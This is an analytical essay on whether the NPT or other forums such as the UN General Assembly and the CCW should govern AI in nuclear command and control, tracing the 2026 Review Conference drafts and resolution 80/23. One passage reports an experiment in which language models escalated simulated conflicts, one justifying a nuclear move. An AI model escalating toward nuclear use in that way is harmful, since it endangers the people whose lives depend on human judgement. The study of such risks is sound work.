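# Is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the right forum for AI in nuclear command and control?

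## What would a forum have to settle, and what is the NPT?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons and some version of such a system. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon States. The other four, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the treaty. Artificial intelligence can now do some of the work inside these systems, such as searching satellite images or combining radar data. Most governments that have spoken on the matter agree that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what that control includes or where to negotiate it. They could do so at the meetings where NPT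 parties review the treaty, in the UN General Assembly, in the bodies attached to other weapons treaties, through voluntary summits and declarations, or in direct talks among the nuclear powers.

### From a warning to a launch order

The American nuclear command and control system is the best documented. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of 30 specialists, says the system has more than 250 separate programs, sensors and pieces of equipment. They serve five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, managing the forces and directing them.

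A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, and minutes later a ground radar detects objects in flight. Computers turn the signals into tracks. Officers then judge whether the tracks are missiles, where they are heading and whether the sensors are working. Automation at this stage is decades old, and the United States uses rule-based software, in which programmers write every instruction, to combine warning data from several command centres. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples, could go further. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to weed out false tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor has failed.

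Meanwhile, intelligence analysts judge whether an attack is plausible by checking, for example, whether the adversary has moved its mobile launchers or whether a crisis would explain an attack. AI can search imagery for launch preparations and merge the results with other reporting. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon is already seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence, a related field that uses much the same kind of sensor data.

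The warning now reaches the president and advisers, with an assessment and a menu of options that planners drew up long before. AI might have helped write those plans, and it might also rank the options or predict the adversary's next move. Small choices in how a system presents information matter at this stage. Jon Wolfsthal, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could be based on the same satellite picture.

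A presidential launch order travels as a coded message to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who check that it is genuine before they act. AI could help verify identities and signals, keep links working under jamming and defend the networks against intruders. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) name NC3 cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon's work continues, but they found in June 2026 that, overall, nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office functions. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis feeds the warning process even if it is not counted as part of NC3.

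### Two meanings of human control

*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) quotes two wordings that governments have used for human control. In a 2022 paper for NPT parties, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The 2024 US–China statement affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

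Under the narrow wording, software could classify the tracks, rule out a sensor fault, estimate the size of the attack and recommend a response. A state would still be keeping its promise as long as a president approved the response. The broad wording would also require people to stay in control of the important steps before and after that approval.

The case people usually cite for human control shows why this difference matters. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, when it signalled several American missile launches. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. But he had no authority to launch anything; his job was to inform the people who did. A state could automate that job and still keep the narrow promise.

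In a more recent incident, nobody stepped in as Petrov had until very late. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says that in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board it. An analyst working with AI had got the cargo wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), citing the same CNN investigation, adds that military planes were in the air before anyone found the error. Humans made every decision. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst had used the software. The episode did not involve nuclear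 command, but it does show how a bad machine-assisted assessment can pass through a chain of people who each have the power to stop it.

The broad wording also has problems, since no one has defined "critical". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find that no state has fully spelled out which actions must stay in human hands. States also differ on what control means. Some take it to mean a human "in the loop", usually a person who must approve each action, and others a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, adds that the meaning of control becomes unclear once leaders rely on AI-generated assessments,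 or events move so fast that they have to. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. A forum that only repeated the narrow sentence would leave most of this work undone.

### What could go wrong, and what states hope to gain

Bad input is the most obvious danger. A model may report a missile that does not exist or fail to detect a real one, and an adversary may tamper with its training data. Developers also have little to train on, because there have been so few real nuclear crises. Saltini also cites an experiment in which five language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. One model's output justified a nuclear move with the words "I just want to have peace in the world". Those models were unmodified and are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.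 The shortage of real cases is harder to fix, because better models do not provide more of them.

The person reading the screen may trust a machine's output over their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Studies of other fields suggest that it grows under time pressure. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop doubted that an officer would readily contradict an AI system that had reported a launch. Skills may also fade as people come to depend on the software.

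Faster processing might give a leader extra minutes to think, but it might also push both sides to act sooner, leaving less time than before. Time pressure is greatest where distances are short. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that during the fighting of May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. They think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI.

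States interested in AI expect fewer false alarms, a fuller picture and more time. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could automate data collection and speed up data sharing with allies while keeping a human in the loop. Saltini finds a rough consensus among the five nuclear-weapon States on using AI for intelligence collection, sensor guidance and decision support. Russia has not formally pledged to keep humans in control, but the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in late 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out later.

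Nobody outside government can tell how large the benefits are. The workshop participants knew of no American process for comparing an AI proposal with other ways of gaining time, such as changing doctrine to remove the need for a quick launch. They saw little risk in predictive maintenance and logistics, and much more in planning, targeting and decision support. A forum therefore has to separate the uses states may want to encourage from those they may want to forbid.

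### The treaty and its review meetings

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It is a bargain between five nuclear-weapon States, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all other parties. The five may not pass nuclear weapons to anyone. The other parties give up the right to acquire them and accept international inspections of their nuclear materials. In return, they have access to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons hold that the five have not kept their side of the bargain, and this grievance affects every discussion of nuclear risk under the treaty.

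No article of the NPT deals with how a state commands the weapons it has, so AI in NC3 has to be raised under Article VI or as part of reducing nuclear risks in general. Saltini, who wanted the European Union to put AI on the NPT agenda, argued that states see AI as a source of strategic advantage, that this may increase their reliance on nuclear weapons, and that greater reliance undermines the disarmament promise in Article VI. When Saltini was writing, in February 2025, there had been no significant discussion of AI in the NPT. A sceptic could answer that a safer warning system does nothing for disarmament and may even make nuclear arsenals easier to defend politically.

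The parties meet at a Review Conference, normally every five years and most recently in 2026, after sessions of a Preparatory Committee. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) contains the draft rules for the latest conference, which assign Article VI to the first of three main committees. Under rule 28, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus before they vote on a matter of substance. If they still disagree, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and tries again to bring them to agreement. After that, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a text, provided they also make up a majority of the states taking part. In practice, the parties hold out for consensus, so one objector can block a final document, as Russia did in 2022. Outvoting a nuclear-armed state would achieve little anyway, because that state would still decide how to run its own command system.

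A final document is a political commitment and does not change the treaty. Amending the NPT would require approval from a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so creating new binding law through amendment is close to impossible.

The larger gap is that India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Su and colleagues regard non-membership as an added obstacle to engaging these states on AI, and Israel's government does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. They also found that India, Israel and North Korea, together with Russia, had taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons by October 2025.

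### How to compare the venues

Five questions bring out the differences between the NPT and its rivals.

1. Which of the nine nuclear-armed states take part? Only they can change how their command systems work. Other states can press them and may suffer the consequences of an error, which is a reason to include them, but they cannot carry out the promise.
2. Does the mandate cover nuclear weapons? A body for conventional arms may have spent years on human control and still lack the authority to apply it to a nuclear launch. A disarmament body has the authority, along with members who worry that a pledge of human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons sound acceptable.
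3. How does the venue take decisions? Consensus gives every member a veto, and gives a text more weight if it survives. Majority voting produces texts more easily, sometimes without the states that matter most.
4. Can participants discuss secret matters? NC3 is among the most closely guarded things a state possesses. Officials will not explain to some 190 delegations where their software sits. Two governments might tell each other a little more, though even then, as Saltini points out, neither has a simple way to check.
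5. What can it produce? The possibilities run from a shared principle, through national declarations and confidence-building measures such as hotlines and notifications, to binding law.

The last question depends on what states mean by human control. They can make the narrow promise in one sentence, but the broad one has to cover particular functions, so it needs at least national declarations in which each government says which functions it will and will not hand to a machine.

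### SIPRI's answer in October 2025

Su and colleagues considered which forum to use but did not choose one. They thought a new body dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons was unrealistic because nuclear-armed states have bad relations, lack trust in one another and have made very unequal progress in military AI. The existing venues each have a structural fault. The NPT and the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon States leave out some nuclear-armed states, and the debate on autonomous weapons is tied to a convention on conventional arms.

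They instead proposed a sequence of talks. In the short term, states would discuss reducing risk, bilaterally or in groups, because that framing had already allowed constructive dialogue and some modest results on crisis communication. Ideas would develop in informal gatherings, namely the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and the working groups of a US-led initiative called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. More focused talks could follow among the five, or eventually in a UN body such as a group of governmental experts. The proposed measures were mostly modest, including national declarations on AI in nuclear forces and hotlines for AI-related incidents. They also suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they considered achievable because no state is thought to operate one yet.

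The weak point in the sequence is the step to talks among the five nuclear-weapon states. Su and colleagues fault the NPT for leaving out four nuclear-armed states, but these talks would leave out the same four and all the non-nuclear states as well. The case for that step has to rest on secrecy and the small number of participants, and India and Pakistan, where warning times are shortest, would still need separate talks. The SIPRI report also appeared before the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command and before the 2026 Review Conference, so its judgement of what was realistic had not been tested against either.

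## What happened when states took the issue to the NPT?

At the Review Conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, NPT parties tried to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. The draft they started from called for it, but the final draft, sixteen days later, did not mention it. The conference ended without adopting any substantive text. Whether this counts against the NPT depends on why the wording disappeared. If one government refused to accept it, that government would also refuse in any other forum, whereas a fault in the NPT's review process would not carry over.

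### What the NPT has in its favour

All five nuclear-weapon States attend NPT meetings, and so do most of the states that a nuclear mistake would harm. Reducing the risk of nuclear war is already on the agenda, so a government can raise AI without first getting a new mandate.

Three of the five nuclear-weapon states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, made their most demanding promise within the NPT, using the broad wording in their paper for the 2022 Review Conference. The United States repeated the point in its national report to the 2026 conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, it pledged to keep people involved in the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States and China made their narrower 2024 promise outside the treaty. The 2022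 conference gave the three allies an occasion and an audience for their pledge, but they wrote it themselves, and the other parties neither negotiated nor adopted it.

The reports that NPT parties write for one another have also been useful. The 2010 Review Conference, the last to reach consensus, asked for them. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, quotes Russia's 2026 report, which says Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and calls this approach a constant despite technological progress. Its author knew of no earlier Russian statement of the kind. In December 2024 Russia had told the UN only that it considered human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint". "Involvement" may mean less than control, and the passage does not say which functions it covers. But it is a national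 declaration, the least that the broad promise would require, and Russia made it in response to an NPT request.

### What counts against it

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan would have no obligations under even a perfect NPT text. The practice of consensus also means that an unrelated dispute can block any paragraph. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

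The dispute over disarmament extended to the opening words of the paragraph on human control. Many states without nuclear weapons suspect that talk of reducing risk lets the five nuclear-weapon states put off giving up their arsenals. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) quotes Mexico's warning that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states "may even serve to idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons". Russia maintains that the conditions for disarmament do not exist. The paragraph began "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and Russia wanted the document to use "ultimate and complete elimination" instead. A government could dislike this opening even if it agreed with everything in the paragraph about machines.

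Alvira has proposed that parties begin with less sensitive uses of AI, such as safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments have fewer secrets to protect there than in their command systems. In 2026, however, safeguards were no easier politically. At the 18 May plenary, Russia and Iran asked to delete a sentence against undermining the IAEA's authority, while Australia, France and the United Kingdom insisted on keeping it, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). Iran also wanted to remove four other paragraphs on safeguards as too detailed and leave their subject to the IAEA in Vienna. A proposal on AI in safeguards would have been caught up in these disputes, and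 the IAEA's own meetings look like a better place for it.

The 2024 preparatory session in Geneva ended with a *Chair's summary* (United Nations, 2024), which the chair described as neither agreed language nor a consensus. The 2025 session also closed without agreement, although Kimball (2025) reported in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* that the parties had come close to a deal on improving the review process. So when the conference opened, supporters of human control had no agreed NPT language on AI to quote to reluctant governments.

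### From the zero draft to Rev.4

The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page "zero draft" on 6 May and then revised it four times. The table shows the wording on human control and technology in all five versions.

| Draft | Date | Human control | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference in command and control |
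| Rev.1 | 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, with the words "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", again over decisions to employ the weapons | AI still named; command and control gone; possible benefits added |
| Rev.3 | 21 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
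| Rev.4 | 22 May | Nothing | The same general phrase |

The Rev.1 wording comes only from an unsigned online comparison of the drafts, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, whose content is labelled unverified. The wording is probably right, because the comparison's quotations from the zero draft match the UN's text, and the quotations in a companion document on Rev.2 match the phrase that other observers published.

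Rev.1 changed the object of control in the zero draft from the weapons to the decision to use them. Some of the pressure for this came from states that wanted a stronger text, although the change looks like a retreat to the narrow promise and may well have suited the nuclear powers, whose own statements on the subject Rev.1 also welcomed. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that several states wanted the zero draft to require effective human control over decisions on nuclear use, and that several complained it did too little about AI in nuclear command and control.

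Those states got the words "artificial intelligence" into Rev.1. Rev.2 dropped the only reference to command and control, which had concerned interference with those systems rather than the software inside them. Rev.2 was the strongest version on the principle because it now required control to be "full and effective". But no version dealt directly with AI that classifies a radar track or ranks a president's options. Even if the parties had adopted Rev.2 unchanged, they would have left most of the work on its broad promise for later talks.

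Rev.3 dropped the wording. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared Rev.3 with Rev.2 on the day Rev.3 came out and found that Viet had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45. Rev.2 had urged the nuclear-weapon States to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", including low alert levels and agreements to notify one another. Under Rev.3 they would only "explore voluntary measures", and emerging technologies became one of several topics to discuss. Elbahtimy expected the change to ease the objections of states reluctant to accept constraints on military AI, and called it a clear setback for the others.

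Rauf, a former IAEA official, says the deletion came a day later, in the final draft. Elbahtimy's date is more convincing because it rests on a comparison made before the final draft existed. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares only the first and last drafts, so it doesn't show when the deletion happened. It shows that Rev.4 contained the same general phrase about emerging technologies that Elbahtimy found in Rev.3.

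### Did Russia object alone?

Support for the wording was broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those who endorsed some version of it. Cambodia said that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the reference to AI unnecessary. Rauf writes that Russia "alone" had opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts, and that it insisted on wording so hedged that it was meaningless.

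The public record of the last week does not confirm the word "alone". On Monday 18 May, Viet let observers watch delegates go through Rev.2 paragraph by paragraph. When they reached paragraph 6, Viet pointed out that 85 remained, and by evening they were still arguing about safeguards. Human control was in paragraph 59. *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026), from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, reports that some parties asked for a closed meeting on Tuesday. The group's own account of the talks stops at paragraph 14. Any other governments that wanted paragraph 59 removed could have said so in private.

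Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, and infer that they want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. This goes further than their evidence, since Russia is the only objector they name. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised more than Rev.2 called for, and China had affirmed the narrow promise in its 2024 statement with the United States.

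The other four may still share some responsibility for the paragraph's removal. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. Nuclear-weapon States had also opposed Mexico's General Assembly resolution on human control the previous autumn. A government can keep its own pledge and still be content to see a collective version dropped, because other states could use the collective version to question that government. None of these accounts describes any of the four defending the paragraph.

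Russia's position is harder to explain, since it had just put much the same principle in its own report. But the drafts also asked parties to hold "transparent and evidence-based discussions" aimed at agreeing on measures against the risks. Strategic Simplicity points out that, in its report, Russia denied that more transparency reliably reduces danger and said it would not pursue risk reduction within the group of five. Russia may have been willing to declare its practice but not to answer questions about it. In that case, a bare statement of principle would have had a better chance in 2026 than the proposed text, though it would also have been worth less.

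### The collapse over Iran

The human-control wording was dropped a day before the conference failed and played no part in the failure. The dispute was over a line in the final draft that said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and never put the document to a decision. He said afterwards that more than one section had caused difficulties, but called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason". The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept Rev.4, and blamed Iran.

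Even if Russia had accepted paragraph 59, it would have failed with everything else, because the parties treat the outcome document as a package. On the last afternoon, the United States proposed that the conference adopt the paragraphs on strengthening the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the proposal, China said that taking out one part of the package was not feasible, and Viet found no consensus for it. A proposal to adopt a popular paragraph on AI separately would probably also have been refused. This is a defect of the forum and has little to do with Russia's views on AI, since human control could have had the support of every party and still failed because of Iran.

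Consensus did not always give the nuclear powers what they wanted, though. The United States also tried to remove from the draft support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the 1996 agreement against all nuclear test explosions, which has yet to enter into force. Flatoff and Kimball credit the attempt's failure to the vast majority of states that support the treaty. The final draft still underscored the need for nuclear-weapon States to ratify it, and Washington was prepared to accept that. The test ban had 187 signatories and decades of agreed NPT language behind it, whereas human control was a new issue. When Viet halved the text, supporters of human control either could not or did not make it a condition of their consent.

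This makes the Russian objection look less like an absolute veto. A determined majority might have kept a sentence on human control in the draft and left Russia to decide whether to block consensus over it. Russia did block consensus in 2022 over Zaporizhzhia, but there it had territory and a war at stake. It is less clear that it would have done so over a principle it says it already follows.

Another venue would not change Russia's mind, even if the other states could outvote it there. But they could negotiate the issue separately from the rest of the NPT package, and they would not have to wait for the next preparatory meeting in 2028 or the next Review Conference in 2031. The attendance of all five nuclear-weapon states at NPT meetings may also become less useful, because the American delegate said on the last day that the Review Conference process might have lost its relevance.

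The national reports offer a smaller opening to raise the issue. Under Rev.3, each of the five would have faced a session on its report at future Review Conferences, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected other parties' questions in advance. Rauf notes that Viet moved these discussions from open to private meetings in the final draft. The plan then failed with the rest of the document. But the reports already exist, and any party can ask Russia which parts of its warning and command system "decisive human involvement" covers.

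## Do UN bodies and other treaties offer a better route?

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on human control nearly six months before the NPT parties failed to agree on a sentence about it. All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Assembly, including the four outside the NPT. None of them has a veto there, so Russia could vote against the resolution but could not block it. But Assembly resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations, and none of the nine voted for this one in committee.

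### Two sets of resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea drafted UN General Assembly resolutions 79/239 of December 2024 and 80/58 of December 2025, which cover military AI in general. Mexico drafted resolution 80/23, which covers only AI in nuclear command. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes Mexico's text as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risk from AI in nuclear command.

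The general resolution drew far more support than the nuclear one. The Assembly adopted both on 1 December 2025, the general one by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions and the nuclear one by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed the general resolution. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained. The general resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026.

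The United States directed its objection to global governance of AI at this general resolution. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for the 2024 version, and Klare connects the change to President Trump's goal of winning a race for dominance in AI. This objection is weaker against 80/23, because governments already have sole control of nuclear command systems.

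Russia also objected to the general resolution. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate, its delegate criticizes "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use. Russia thought the UN Disarmament Commission, which already had new technologies on its agenda, could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

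The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they contain AI (paragraph 1). This goes well beyond the decision to launch and, read literally, covers every part of NC3, so it is at least as wide as the broad promise France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022. But the text does not define control or oversight, so a government could claim to comply by having one officer supervise a largely automatic chain.

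Paragraph 2 would achieve more if governments acted on it. It urges nuclear-weapon States to publish policies that affirm human control, put it into practice and rule out systems that independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons. They would then report these measures to "relevant forums", voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. Such policies would be close to the national declarations that the broad promise needs.

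The resolution is less clear about who has to publish them, because it does not say whether "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning. India and North Korea both called themselves nuclear-weapon States in the committee debate, so they would struggle to argue that the term excludes them. Israel and Pakistan did not use the term.

In paragraph 3 of resolution 80/23, the General Assembly asks states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in the existing disarmament bodies, at meetings of treaty parties and in regional forums. This left the subject open to other forums, so a government could support both the resolution and an NPT text without contradiction. The NPT Review Conference was the obvious next forum, but it dropped the wording.

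Paragraph 4 put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. Supporters can try to renew the item every year, whereas the NPT parties will not meet again until 2028. Mexico had told the committee that the draft created no new process and had no budgetary implications.

Switzerland voted for the resolution but said that it did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up work should proceed (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Both criticisms are fair. The resolution has a wider scope than any of the NPT drafts, but it gives no more help in deciding whether software may classify a radar track without a person checking the result.

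### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Draft resolutions on disarmament first go to the Assembly's First Committee. Klare dates the committee's vote on the nuclear text to 6 November 2025, but the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives 31 October. The official date is right, since France spoke "after the vote" on 31 October and several other governments explained their votes on 3 November. The committee took up the general AI resolution on 6 November, which probably explains Klare's date.

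The committee approved the nuclear text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. A state may also give an explanation of vote, a formal statement of its reasons.

| State | Committee vote on the nuclear text | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Its statement before the vote dealt only with a Japanese resolution |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Too little about the benefits of AI; all three repeated their own pledge |
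| India | Abstained | Key concepts are unsettled, and AI could improve nuclear command |
| Israel | Against | Its statements dealt with other resolutions |
| North Korea | Against | Its statement dealt with other resolutions |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Its statement dealt with other resolutions |
| Russia | Against | Premature, and mainly a matter for states with nuclear weapons |

In the plenary vote a month later, the same six opposed the resolution, joined by Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

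*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The committee vote suggests a slightly different divide, largely between states that depend on nuclear deterrence, their own or an ally's, and states that do not. NATO's three nuclear powers voted against the resolution, and its other 29 members abstained. Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection, abstained too. Australia was the main exception to this pattern.

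### Objections to the text, and to discussing it at all

France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. Japan gave a similar reason for abstaining, and India added that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Australia and Switzerland voted in favour but also wanted more on how AI could reduce nuclear risk. The resolution mentions opportunities, chiefly in verifying disarmament, but not reducing false alarms or giving leaders more time.

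If this were the real obstacle, Mexico could remove much of it by adding a sentence or two. A text that praised AI in warning systems might attract Japan, but it might also lose some of the resolution's present supporters. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament during the negotiations, and complained that the nuclear-weapon States "still elected to turn their back".

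A separate vote on paragraph 4, which only kept the subject on the agenda for the following year, casts doubt on the explanation from the three Western nuclear powers. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the resolution as a whole but voted for paragraph 4, as one would expect of governments that wanted a better text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, along with Russia and Israel. They seem to have objected to the Assembly discussing the matter at all, whatever the balance between risks and benefits.

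The three states opposed Resolution 80/23 but kept their own broad pledge, which they repeated in the same statement. For the United States, this meant that the Trump administration was standing by words the Biden administration had agreed to in 2022. All three reject the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), but that does not explain their opposition, because Mexico's text does not mention the treaty. Their statement names four other resolutions that do. Resolution 80/23 would have added to their pledge a request to publish how they carry it out and an annual occasion for other states to ask about it.

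Russia objected more openly to the forum. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from strategic stability, the wider military balance between nuclear powers. He said talks should take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential" because the subject is so sensitive. He also argued that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any declaration would be speculative and open to different readings.

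The point about definitions has some merit, and India and Switzerland raised versions of it. But states usually arrive at shared definitions by negotiating, which is what paragraph 3 asks for. Russia also declared "decisive human involvement" in its NPT report a few months later without defining the phrase. In the same report, it declined to pursue risk reduction within the group of five, which is hard to reconcile with its preference for talks among nuclear-armed states.

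China's position is the hardest to interpret. The resolution takes note of China's 2024 statement with the United States and urges other states to make similar ones. In its remarks on the Japanese resolution, China objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and said that each country should take such measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. It may have had the same worry about a call to publish policies on nuclear command.

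India's explanation of its vote was a small gain that the NPT could not have produced. Its delegate told the committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Only weeks earlier, Su and colleagues had found that India had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. India made only the narrow promise, but the statement puts a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT on record, and India made it because it had to explain its vote. Pakistan made no comparable statement, but it was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states that voted to keep a preamble paragraph warning that AI's technical faults could lead to accidental nuclear use.

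### Could the Assembly set up its own talks?

The Assembly can go beyond recommendations and create a group of experts by majority vote. In the same session, for example, Brazil and Norway proposed a scientific and technical group on how to verify nuclear disarmament, and the First Committee approved it by 167 votes to 2. Russia and the United States voted against, and Israel abstained. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom voted in favour.

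A similar group on AI in nuclear command could spend several years on the questions that 80/23 leaves open, such as which functions need a human decision and what information a person must have before approving a machine's advice. It would not have to wait for agreement on Iran or the Middle East, and it could include India and Pakistan.

A majority cannot make a state join an expert group or accept its work, as Russia's reaction to the verification group shows. Its delegate said Russia would not take part, would not treat the group's papers as authoritative, and would expect any future negotiation to work out verification again from the beginning. The United States objected to the cost. An expert group on nuclear command would face the same resistance on a more secret subject, and probably from more governments, since France and the United Kingdom would not even vote to keep AI on the agenda.

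Research institutions could do some of this work with less at stake. All five nuclear-weapon States fund the centre on AI, peace and security at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Its experts can compare definitions or run exercises without committing any government, but that also means they cannot negotiate. Funding from a foreign ministry also does not show that the officers who run a command system will talk to the centre's experts.

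### Human control in the conventional weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties, all except North Korea. They include India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, as well as the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognises. CCW diplomats have debated human control of autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

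The CCW talks have a mandate that does not fit nuclear command, and the word "conventional" in the treaty's name is not the main reason. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Most of the AI that might enter nuclear command is not a weapon, so a rule that a person must approve every attack would add nothing to the narrow promise. The CCW could at most contribute ideas about what makes a person's approval meaningful, such as enough time and enough understanding of the system.

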